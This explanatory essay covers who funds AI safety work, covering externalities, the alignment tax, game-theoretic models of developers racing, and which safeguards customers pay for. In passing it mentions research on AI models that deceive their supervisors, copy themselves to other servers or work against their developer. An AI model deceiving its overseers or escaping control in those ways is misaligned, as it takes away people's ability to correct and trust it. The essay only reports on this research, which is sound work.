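# Who pays for AI safety work, and how safety spending competes with commercial incentives at AI developers

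## What AI safety work is and why it needs a payer

AI safety work is the research, testing and safeguards meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable. There it competes for money, staff and computer chips with capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and with running existing models for paying customers.

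A frontier developer can use a month of computing power to train a stronger model to sell, or to test its existing model for ways it could fail or help someone do damage. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats a developer's computing power as one pool with three uses. Its example assumes that 50 percent goes to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also described its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in an October 2026 prospectus for a share sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The prospectus also said that customers wanted more computing power than the company had. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, or about $1.5 billion a month.

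So a month of testing costs money, and companies do sometimes accept that cost. Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In Gan's model, a developer can free up computing power for safety by giving customers less service now or by cutting capability research, which delays every later model. Most of the people a safer model would protect have no say in that decision and pay nothing towards it.

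### Four kinds of safety work

Some definitions of AI safety work are broader than others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) includes any measure that aims to prevent accidents, misuse or other harmful consequences of AI, from privacy violations to long-term threats to human agency. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers only technical research towards systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. It found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. To understand who pays, it is more useful to sort safety work by who benefits, which gives four kinds.

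Product reliability work aims to stop a model from inventing facts or behaving erratically in unfamiliar situations. Customers benefit from it, so developers can charge for it. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kinds of answers they rated highly. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but Delaney and colleagues judge that its largest benefit to companies has been more helpful products. Work of this kind made up 31 of the 80 papers they reviewed.

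Misuse safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for signs of abuse. They mainly benefit people who would otherwise be victims of fraud or attacks. Paying customers gain little directly, and they lose something whenever a filter blocks a legitimate question. A developer can recover part of the cost by protecting its reputation, since a scandal puts off both customers and recruits, but few subscribers would probably pay extra to have their own requests screened.

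Evaluation means testing what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release, for instance whether it can help design a biological weapon or copy itself to another server. The results help the company, regulators and the public make decisions about the model. A developer can advertise good results but loses money on bad ones, and Delaney and colleagues point out that this gives companies a reason to write tests that are too easy. Outside testers hired by the companies may have the same incentive. Delaney and colleagues therefore see a case for governments and philanthropists to fund evaluation, however much the companies spend on it.

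Other research aims to keep future AI systems under human control. It covers problems such as how to supervise a model whose work its supervisors can no longer check, and how to detect a model that deceives them. If this research succeeds, everyone benefits, including competitors and people who never use AI, and most of the benefit comes later, so a developer has no one to charge for it. Some of it may also make the product worse, because the persistence that lets an AI system manage a supply chain is close to the tendency this research tries to restrain. Delaney and colleagues found three papers on power-seeking by AI systems, one that built small demonstrations of deception to test remedies, and none on techniques for making a model safe to use when it may be working against its developer. Their count stops in mid-2024, so it does not show how much such work exists today, but their reasoning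 about incentives does not depend on the date. They expected that, without money from outside the companies, progress would be slow on demonstrations of deception, risks from interactions between AI systems, and new designs that are safe from the start.

Even where buyers want safety, the developer of the underlying model may not receive the full value of providing it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may invest less than would maximise either industry profit or the welfare of the whole market, because part of the gain from its safety spending goes to others in the chain.

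### Externalities, public goods and the alignment tax

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. For example, a subscriber to an image generator might use it to make a sexual picture of a classmate without her consent. The developer gets its fee and the subscriber gets the picture, but the classmate, who had no part in the sale, bears the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale, in which firms that put unverified AI agents to work keep the gains while the risk spreads across society. One remedy it proposes is liability, which would make the firms pay for the harm.

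A public good is something everyone can use once it exists, whether or not they paid for it. If a developer publishes a good test for whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, every rival can run it, and one company's use takes nothing away from another's. Blomquist and colleagues contrast public goods with academic journals, which many people can read but publishers can restrict, and with ocean fish, which nobody can restrict but which run out. Their standard example of a public good is a stable climate. They argue that safety has private costs and shared benefits, so each company or country has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

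A developer can keep its test secret, which protects its investment but leaves every other company to write the test again. The knowledge that research produces can be shared without loss, but the chips, funding and specialised staff it needs are scarce. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that this kind of research has fixed costs that somebody must pay before anyone knows whether it will work, and concludes that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply. The conventional answer is public grants. A less conventional one, from the same paper, is to require AI companies to insure themselves through a body they own jointly, which would in effect make them fund safety research together.

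The distinction between externality and public good matters for policy. Liability could give a company good reason to fix its own model by making it pay for the harm that model does. The company would still have little reason to pay for knowledge that mostly makes its competitors' models safer.

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with making an AI system safe. "Alignment" here means getting the system to act as its developer intends. One example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, separate models that guard against misuse by screening what users type and what Claude answers. In the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The tax can fall with further work. Of the four versions in *Constitutional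 Classifiers++* (2026), the latest was the hardest to defeat and used the least computing power.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who helped build OpenAI's early chat models, describes performance, development and time taxes in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is the ability an aligned model loses relative to an unaligned one. Leike proposed measuring it in computing power, so a model that must answer twice and keep the better answer to match its unaligned counterpart carries a 100 percent tax. The development tax covers researchers' time, computing and payments to human raters. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback, he roughly guessed that this tax was between 5 and 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. The time tax was about nine months for that first round of alignment training, though a later round could take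 three. He thought even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers.

The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Alignment made the product better, but the comparison left out content restrictions, which may impose a tax.

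Researchers disagree about whether safety training always reduces a model's ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the loss in its definition, using the word "inevitably", and some experiments support this. In one, researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that the studies measure different aspects of the trade-off and do not justify assuming a loss. InstructGPT supports the cautious view. Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much less useful a model's answers to harmless questions become after safety training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the capability lost in reaching a fixed safety target,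 and counts the data and computing used separately. The same method could show a small loss by one of these measures and a large loss by another.

### The market failure in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written by more than 100 experts with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, lists market failure among four obstacles to managing AI risk. Companies have less reason to spend on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and many of the harms fall on third parties. For example, victims of AI-generated intimate imagery suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the developer's costs.

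Competition makes this worse, in their account. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful one, and governments that regard AI as a strategic asset may face the same choice between speed and safety when they compete with each other. Economists use models of racing to try to estimate how much this competition reduces safety spending. The law might counter the pressure by making companies pay for harm, but Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain whether existing liability rules can do so. Responsibility is spread among the developer, the firm that builds an application, the firm that deploys it and the user, and a victim may be unable to show which design choice caused the damage.

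They also describe a trade-off within the product between stronger safeguards and the system's performance or usefulness. This is the alignment tax, treated as a problem for policymakers.

Bengio and colleagues give a careful account of incentives, but they qualify nearly every claim with "may" and do not estimate how much too little companies spend on safety. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence on how well those measures work over time is limited. Economic theory predicts a shortfall in spending, but estimating its size would first require knowing what companies spend now.

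### Why nobody can add up the total

Some work improves both safety and the product, and no rule settles which budget it belongs to. Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between safety research and capability research. Reclassifying learning from human feedback as product development would remove 31 of the 80 papers in their data, cutting their count of the companies' published safety research by almost two fifths. Blomquist and colleagues call the problem "safety-capability entanglement". Some safety measures advance capabilities, and others need advanced capabilities to work.

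Paper counts may also understate safety work, because companies have reasons not to publish. A method that makes models both safer and more capable is worth keeping from rivals, and describing a defence may help attackers get around it.

Financial accounts do not help much either. Tom's Hardware lists serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing as the three main costs in Anthropic's filing. Safety is not among them. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of computing in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Safety research is presumably counted under research and development. A filter that runs whenever a customer asks a question would more naturally count as a cost of serving customers, and income lost by delaying a model would not be recorded as a cost.

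Public targets for safety spending also use different measures. Gan notes that OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, while a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets. Converting one figure into the other requires information that companies don't disclose. Gan also observes that outsiders may be able to detect large amounts of computing. It is harder to tell whether the chips are being used for safety research or capability research.

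### The possible payers

Customers pay for safety when it comes as part of a product they want. Developers pay out of revenue or investors' money, and their computing bills run to billions of dollars. Foundations and individual donors, including founders, employees and shareholders made rich by AI, can pay for work that has no buyer. Governments can fund research, run their own tests, or pass laws that oblige developers to spend more. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, calls for faster investment in safety research to keep up with commercially driven gains in capability. Independent checking needs its own buyer, who may be a regulator, an insurer, or the company whose model is being examined.

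## Why competing developers spend less on safety than they would together

AI developers can all want more safety work and be able to afford it, and still not do it, because what each one does depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists study this with game theory. They write down each competitor's choices and payoffs, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where nobody can do better by changing only their own. In some equilibria, every competitor is worse off than if they had all chosen differently.

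### A worked example

The following game is our own simplified illustration and doesn't come from a published paper. Suppose N identical AI developers compete for one prize worth 1, such as lasting leadership of the market. Each has the same fixed budget and puts a share x of it into speed and the rest into safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all the developers' spending on speed. If it wins, disaster strikes with probability d times x and destroys the prize, where d measures how dangerous the technology is. At d = 0.8, a winner that had put its whole budget into speed would face an 80 percent chance of disaster, and one that had put in half would face a 40 percent chance.

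Write S for the combined speed spending of a lab's rivals. The lab's expected winnings are then

x/(x + S) × (1 − dx)

A little more speed raises the lab's chance of winning, at the rate S/(x + S)². It also raises the chance that the lab wins and then loses the prize, at the rate d for each win. The lab stops adding speed where the two effects balance:

S/(x + S)² × (1 − dx) = d × x/(x + S)

Multiplying both sides by (x + S)² gives S(1 − dx) = dx(x + S). The labs are identical, so in equilibrium they all choose the same x, and S equals (N − 1)x. Putting that in and dividing by x leaves (N − 1)(1 − dx) = dNx, which rearranges to

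x = (N − 1) / (d(2N − 1))

The probability of disaster is d times the share of its budget each lab spends on speed, which comes to (N − 1)/(2N − 1) for N labs. That is 1/3 for two labs, 2/5 for three and 4/9 for five, and it stays below 1/2 however many labs join. At d = 0.8, each lab spends 42 percent of its budget on speed if there are two labs, 50 percent if there are three and 56 percent if there are five. A lab with no rivals would spend next to nothing on speed, so most of the risk comes from adding a second lab.

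The probability of disaster no longer depends on the danger level d. If the technology became half as dangerous, three labs would raise the share of their budgets spent on speed from 50 percent to 100 percent, and disaster would be exactly as likely as before. In this model, paying for better safety techniques therefore doesn't make the race safer, although the published models below mostly find that labs offset less of the improvement.

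The table shows what would happen at d = 0.8 if the three labs could agree to cut their speed spending from 50 percent to 25 percent.

| What the three labs do | Expected winnings | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All put 50% into speed | 0.20 each | 40% |
| All put 25% into speed | 0.27 each | 20% |
| One puts in 50%, two put in 25% | 0.30 for the fast lab, 0.20 for each slow one | 30% |
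| One puts in 25%, two put in 50% | 0.16 for the slow lab, 0.24 for each fast one | 36% |

If all the labs slow down together, each lab's expected payoff rises by a third. But once the others have slowed, a lab that goes back to 50 percent wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.30. A lab that slows down alone cuts its expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.16 and barely changes the risk. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

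The example exaggerates by assuming that speed only helps one lab take the prize from another, so the labs together would want to spend almost nothing on speed. In reality, getting a useful technology sooner has some value, and a joint decision would take that into account.

### The first formal model

The idea goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, each team has a level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take. The team with the highest ability minus precautions builds the first powerful AI, and its precautions set the chance that the project succeeds rather than ending in disaster. All teams share the same level of "enmity", which is how much they mind a rival's success. At maximum enmity, teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

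The first formal model of an AI race includes a case in which no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. The equilibrium level of safety is then μ/(en), where μ is the range over which abilities vary, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If enmity is at its maximum and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. But if μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions despite the competition, because skipping them gains too little when ability mostly decides the winner.

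### More competitors, and racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

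The three economists also find a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which firms keep racing even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, that since a catastrophe would hit firms even if they dropped out, they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

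The worked game behaves the same way after one change. Suppose every lab also loses 0.75 in a disaster, whichever lab causes it, and each of the three labs must choose between 25 and 50 percent. If all three race at 50 percent, each expects 0.20 in winnings minus a 40 percent chance of losing 0.75, for a total of −0.10. Slowing down alone gives −0.11. Dropping out while the other two race gives −0.30, because the lab still faces the risk of disaster but has no chance of the prize. So all three race at a loss, although slowing down together would give each +0.12.

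*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for actors deciding when to deploy a dangerous technology. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which they deploy even though the expected value is negative. A higher risk of catastrophe makes deployment less desirable for society, but in this model it does little to deter the actors, so the gap between what they do and what would be best widens.

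Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but raises or lowers the risk depending on which side of the critical market size the industry is on. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then spend on both safety and development. A tax on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms.

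In their model, a firm may also gain by convincingly committing to move more cautiously, because its rivals respond by slowing down too, and all of them can end up better off. That gives self-interested firms a reason to publicly call for a joint slowdown. But rivals may not slow down enough to make a particular commitment worthwhile. In the original worked game, if one of three labs commits to 25 percent, the other two drop only from 50 to about 47 percent, and the committed lab's expected payoff falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

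It is not settled whether additional competitors always make things worse. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses a game in which an unsafe activity threatens every player's survival once it passes an unknown threshold. In that game, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further players reduce recklessness. Polborn also co-wrote the AGI paper, and the two models' results differ because of their assumptions. In both models, two competitors are more dangerous than one, but whether six are more dangerous than three depends on how the disaster occurs.

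### When self-interest is enough

The worked game is played only once, but real developers watch each other for years and can change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms in that position would hold back without government involvement.

In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (pausing) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. As the more advanced firm gets further above the threshold, the hazard usually rises and never falls. "Racing"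 means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means developing at the speed of the threshold, g.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. There are three cases:

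| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

Each cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing instead of racing. Racing adds 1 − g of extra capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), since its rival's progress cancels part of the gain. When the hazard is below this level, racing is worth more to the firms than pacing, and no arrangement to pace can last. If a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down reduces its profit growth by the full (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the hazard is above that higher level.

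When the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and an effective hazard of 0.9. If its rival always races, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. This difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the race going.

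The worked game has the same three cases when a disaster costs every lab something. With three labs choosing between 25 and 50 percent, everyone racing is the only stable outcome if the cost to each lab is below a third of the prize. If the cost is between a third of the prize and the whole prize, everyone racing and everyone slowing down are both stable. If the cost is greater than the prize, only everyone slowing down is stable. The labs that raced at a loss in the earlier example, where the cost was 0.75, were in the middle case, stuck in the worse of the two equilibria their payoffs allowed.

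In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody must therefore punish defectors or change the payoffs, while in the middle case the firms need a reason to believe each other.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises linearly, racing remains an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to full development speed. Pacing also fails if safety has fallen far behind, because a leading firm would rather keep racing than remain at risk during the long wait for safety to reach the threshold.

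Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so a hazard they call "low" may still be much too high for everyone else. In the low-hazard case, the firms do not want to be stopped from racing.

#### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Pacing in the middle case depends on the threat that if one firm speeds up, the other will too. The threat works only if the other firm notices the first one speeding up, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay during which a new model stays inside the company, hidden from its rival.

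Suppose safety advances at half of full development speed and models stay internal for six months. A firm that secretly races instead of pacing its development to safety gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. A longer delay increases this hidden lead and weakens the threat of retaliation. Pacing can be sustained at any delay if the hazard is high enough, but not at all if the hazard is low. In the middle range, if the hazard's ceiling is below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only when the delay is below some maximum. Racing by both firms is an equilibrium in every case.

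Armstrong and colleagues reached roughly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the danger is smallest when teams know nothing about anyone's ability, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to gamble. But their teams choose precautions only once, so they can't detect cheating and respond to it, as firms can in the newer model when there is openness. Real developers deal with each other repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide, at least where the firms have already started to pace.

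### How much of the speed comes from the prize

A lab tends to go too fast because it wants the prize and because it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect of each, using a model in which three labs go through a "takeoff period". The period begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

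Each of the three labs picks a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, with safety held at 5 percent, as in Gan's other paper. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. Finishing early raises a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level. Slowing down lowers the danger because safety knowledge builds up month by month, so people understand more about controlling each new capability when it arrives.

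In the model, racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would put in 0.06 percent, take 69 months and run a 6 percent risk. The research share can be this small because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, or more than eleven times in 69 months. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7 percent, with a 47 percent risk.

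Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Labs acting together would require a reduction of at least 0.25 percent, which equals the loss from waiting. A racing lab would require 8.3 percent. Of that, 0.25 comes from the loss from waiting, 0.5 from the lab bearing only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

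By that result, the prize appears to explain nearly all of the extra risk, but its share depends on which force Gan removes first.

| Forces at work | Research share | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared danger (racing) | 50% | 75% |
| Shared danger only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or about 91 percent of the gap. Removing the shared danger first cuts the risk to 33 percent, so the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will react three times as strongly to any private reason for speed, including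 the prize.

So "91 percent" is a poor number to quote by itself. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk at full speed instead of 75 percent, the contest explains 69 percent if removed first and 44 percent on average. By the average, the shared danger is then the larger cause.

The inputs call for even more caution. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 5 percent safety share is an assumption. Gan also fixes the racing labs' research share at 50 percent in advance, then adjusts the strength of the contest until the labs choose that share. The 18-month race is therefore an input to the model, while the 69 months and the split between causes are results that would change with the inputs. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk below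 about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest would make labs choose 50 percent.

Gan's more robust finding is probably the qualitative one, that a single lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. The worked game gave the same result under quite different assumptions. The risk fell from 40 to 36 percent when one lab slowed down, and to 20 percent when all three did.

Gan also describes an unusual case in which racing labs choose to slow to the common pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added to. This is an idealised form of open source. Real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

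### People and language models in the same game

All of this is theory about rational players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed 338 participants from 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

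*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which later reused the game, gives its payoffs. In each round, both players earn 1.0 if they both choose Safe and 2.0 if they both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player earns 0.6. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players split it. The winner then risks a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which they played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faces no setback risk and keeps the round payments.

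Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how safely people played between the 60 and 90 percent maximum-risk groups, although they had announced in advance that they expected safer play at the higher risk. People's general taste for risk, measured separately, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The payoffs may explain part of this. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player facing a rival who always plays Safe needs only one Unsafe round to win. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one round carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and the player expects about 99 points, compared with 59 for the tie that results from playing Safe throughout. A little Unsafe play adds little risk whatever the maximum, so changing the maximum might not matter much.

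The findings about falling behind come from a later, unplanned analysis of 2,888 decisions, so they are weaker evidence. The clearest pattern is that participants copied their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe (coefficient 0.607). Being ahead or behind had a less certain effect. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296). This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when first-round choices were left out.

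The effect also depended on what the participant had just done. For someone who had played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients have a slightly positive sum, so being ahead made another Unsafe choice a little more likely. The paper's title is therefore too strong. "People copy their rival's recklessness" would be a better summary, and it fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, in which each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

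The setback in this experiment affects only the winner. Participants could not cause a disaster that ruined their opponent, so the experiment tests how the prize influences people but not how they treat a danger they share. Hundreds of strangers playing for a prize also differ greatly from a company with a board, a legal department and staff who can resign in protest.

Pham and colleagues had seven language model endpoints (specific versions of AI systems) play the game, and extended it to races of up to five players. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check of the first experiment. The models used different strategies, and two that chose Unsafe about equally often overall could respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to falling behind. The paper's title describes the models' policies as extreme and the human players as more diverse.

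Tests of whether the models understood the game found that many could recall the rules well but still lost track of the score or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving a model correct arithmetic, or relabeling the two choices, could change how it played even though the game was the same. Races with more players did not become steadily more or less Unsafe. This result doesn't support the prediction that more competitors mean less safety, but it is hardly evidence against it either, because it is unclear whether the models understood what they were doing. The human experiment is still better evidence, though it is also limited.

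### Where the argument is weakest

Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's model are about speed, and firms in them can't choose how much to spend on safety. In the first, safety advances at a fixed rate that no firm controls, and in the second, every lab's safety share is fixed at 5 percent. The argument that competition shrinks safety budgets rests on Armstrong and colleagues, on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and on simple games like the one above, where spending more on one purpose leaves less for the other.

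How much outside funding for safety reduces risk depends on how labs respond. In the worked game, labs use every improvement in safety to go faster, so the risk stays the same. In Gan's model they use only part of it. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk falls from 75 to 66 percent, compared with 63 percent if labs kept their speed. Gan finds the same kind of offset when a rule imposes a larger safety share on every lab, and also concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, would not slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the effect is the opposite, because faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to pace. There is no good evidence yet on which of these is closest to the truth. Gan's partial offset looks like a reasonable middle guess, and under it outside funding would still achieve most of its intended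 reduction in risk.

Assuming that firms are identical is a simplification, and letting them differ can make the predictions more or less reassuring. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team knows every other team's ability, the leading team takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and a large enough lead gives complete safety. A dominant developer could then be careful. In Polborn's less reassuring model, players may value the prize differently, but they all choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. One careless competitor could therefore undo the caution of several others.

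The prisoner's dilemma is also open to challenge. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which is mainly about countries, accepts that the dilemma describes how supporters of racing see the world. It replies that racing adds risks the winner also bears, such as losing control of the AI or provoking a war, and that a country can influence whether its rival races. The paper concedes that racing may be warranted if the rival is certain to race, but argues that nobody can be that sure. In terms of the worked game, it is arguing that a disaster harms each player enough to make mutual restraint stable. Supporters of racing could reply that the rival may not believe this, which in the middle case would be enough to keep the race going.

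So self-interest can produce restraint, but only if developers expect a disaster to harm them a lot compared with what they gain from being ahead. They must also be able to see what their rivals are doing soon enough to respond, and safety must not be so far behind that waiting for it to catch up looks hopeless.

The argument also leaves out buyers. Gan leaves customers' payments out of the labs' payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits depend only on how capable the two firms' systems are, so no customer leaves a firm because its product is unsafe. If customers or investors punished unsafe developers, safety would bring in money during the race, and a lab would have a private reason to pay for it even with rivals close behind.

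## Which kinds of safety customers and investors pay for

Businesses pay for AI safety when an unsafe model would cost them money. If a bank's website chatbot invents a refund policy, the bank has to deal with the complaints, so it has a reason to pay more for a model that rarely does that. Models of AI races leave out these customers, who give developers a way to earn money from safety.

The chatbot business is the best evidence that customers pay for some kinds of safety work. Training on human feedback, a method that came out of safety research, helped turn models that mostly continued whatever text they received into assistants that people would pay for. OpenAI adopted it without a regulator requiring it to. Developers also have a commercial reason to prevent accidents, because a developer whose model embarrasses its business customers should expect to lose some of them or cut its prices.

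That argument is good for safety that protects the buyer but much weaker for safety that protects anyone else. It also depends on buyers being able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

### What business buyers ask for

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, compares four markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments, and developers' internal use. It draws on dozens of confidential interviews with developers, companies that use AI, investors and officials.

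CNAS expects businesses to want more safety than consumers do. Established companies must comply with regulations, and their IT and cybersecurity departments monitor new software. A company that runs critical infrastructure could face lawsuits and bad publicity if an AI system interrupted a lifesaving service. People in the industry generally expect businesses to become the largest source of AI revenue. Anthropic already earns a substantial majority of its revenue from them, and OpenAI, which relies more on consumers, projects that businesses will provide about 40 percent of its revenue by 2030. If those expectations are right, CNAS thinks developers might compete to show that their models are reliable and that people can understand how they work.

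*Cybersecurity and the Enterprise AI Control Layer*, from the market analysts Creative Strategies, describes in more detail what these buyers want. Before a company lets employees use a model, it needs to know what information the model can retrieve and whether the user is allowed to see it. Once an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) starts acting, the company also needs to know on whose authority the agent is acting. If the agent's actions affect the systems the business runs on, the company needs a way to control those actions as they happen.

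All of these controls protect the buyer's own data and systems. A company could have them all in place and still have a model that would help a stranger plan a cyberattack on someone else.

Both sources describe what buyers want, which is easier to find out than what they pay for. CNAS cites one sign that caution affects purchases. Census Bureau surveys available in spring 2026 found that only 18 percent of US businesses were using AI for any business function, and CNAS suggests that legal and security teams may be holding adoption back by banning AI or allowing only low-risk uses. But a company that buys no AI isn't paying for AI safety, and its caution gives developers a reason to spend on safety only if a safer product could win it over.

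#### Why buyers struggle to choose the safer model

Buyers can pay extra for a safer model only if they can tell which models are safer. Developers publish a model card with each new model, describing what the model can do and how it performed in tests. CNAS points out that these cards follow no common standard and seem to be written mainly for other AI developers. Independent organisations such as METR and Epoch also assess models, but mostly for researchers.

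A developer that spent more on safety would find it hard to charge more if buyers couldn't see the difference. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two assistants for booking appointments. Both might run on the same model, and neither the model card nor outside assessments would show how often either assistant will give a patient dangerous advice. CNAS expects some buyers in this position to end up with riskier AI than they wanted, and others to buy none.

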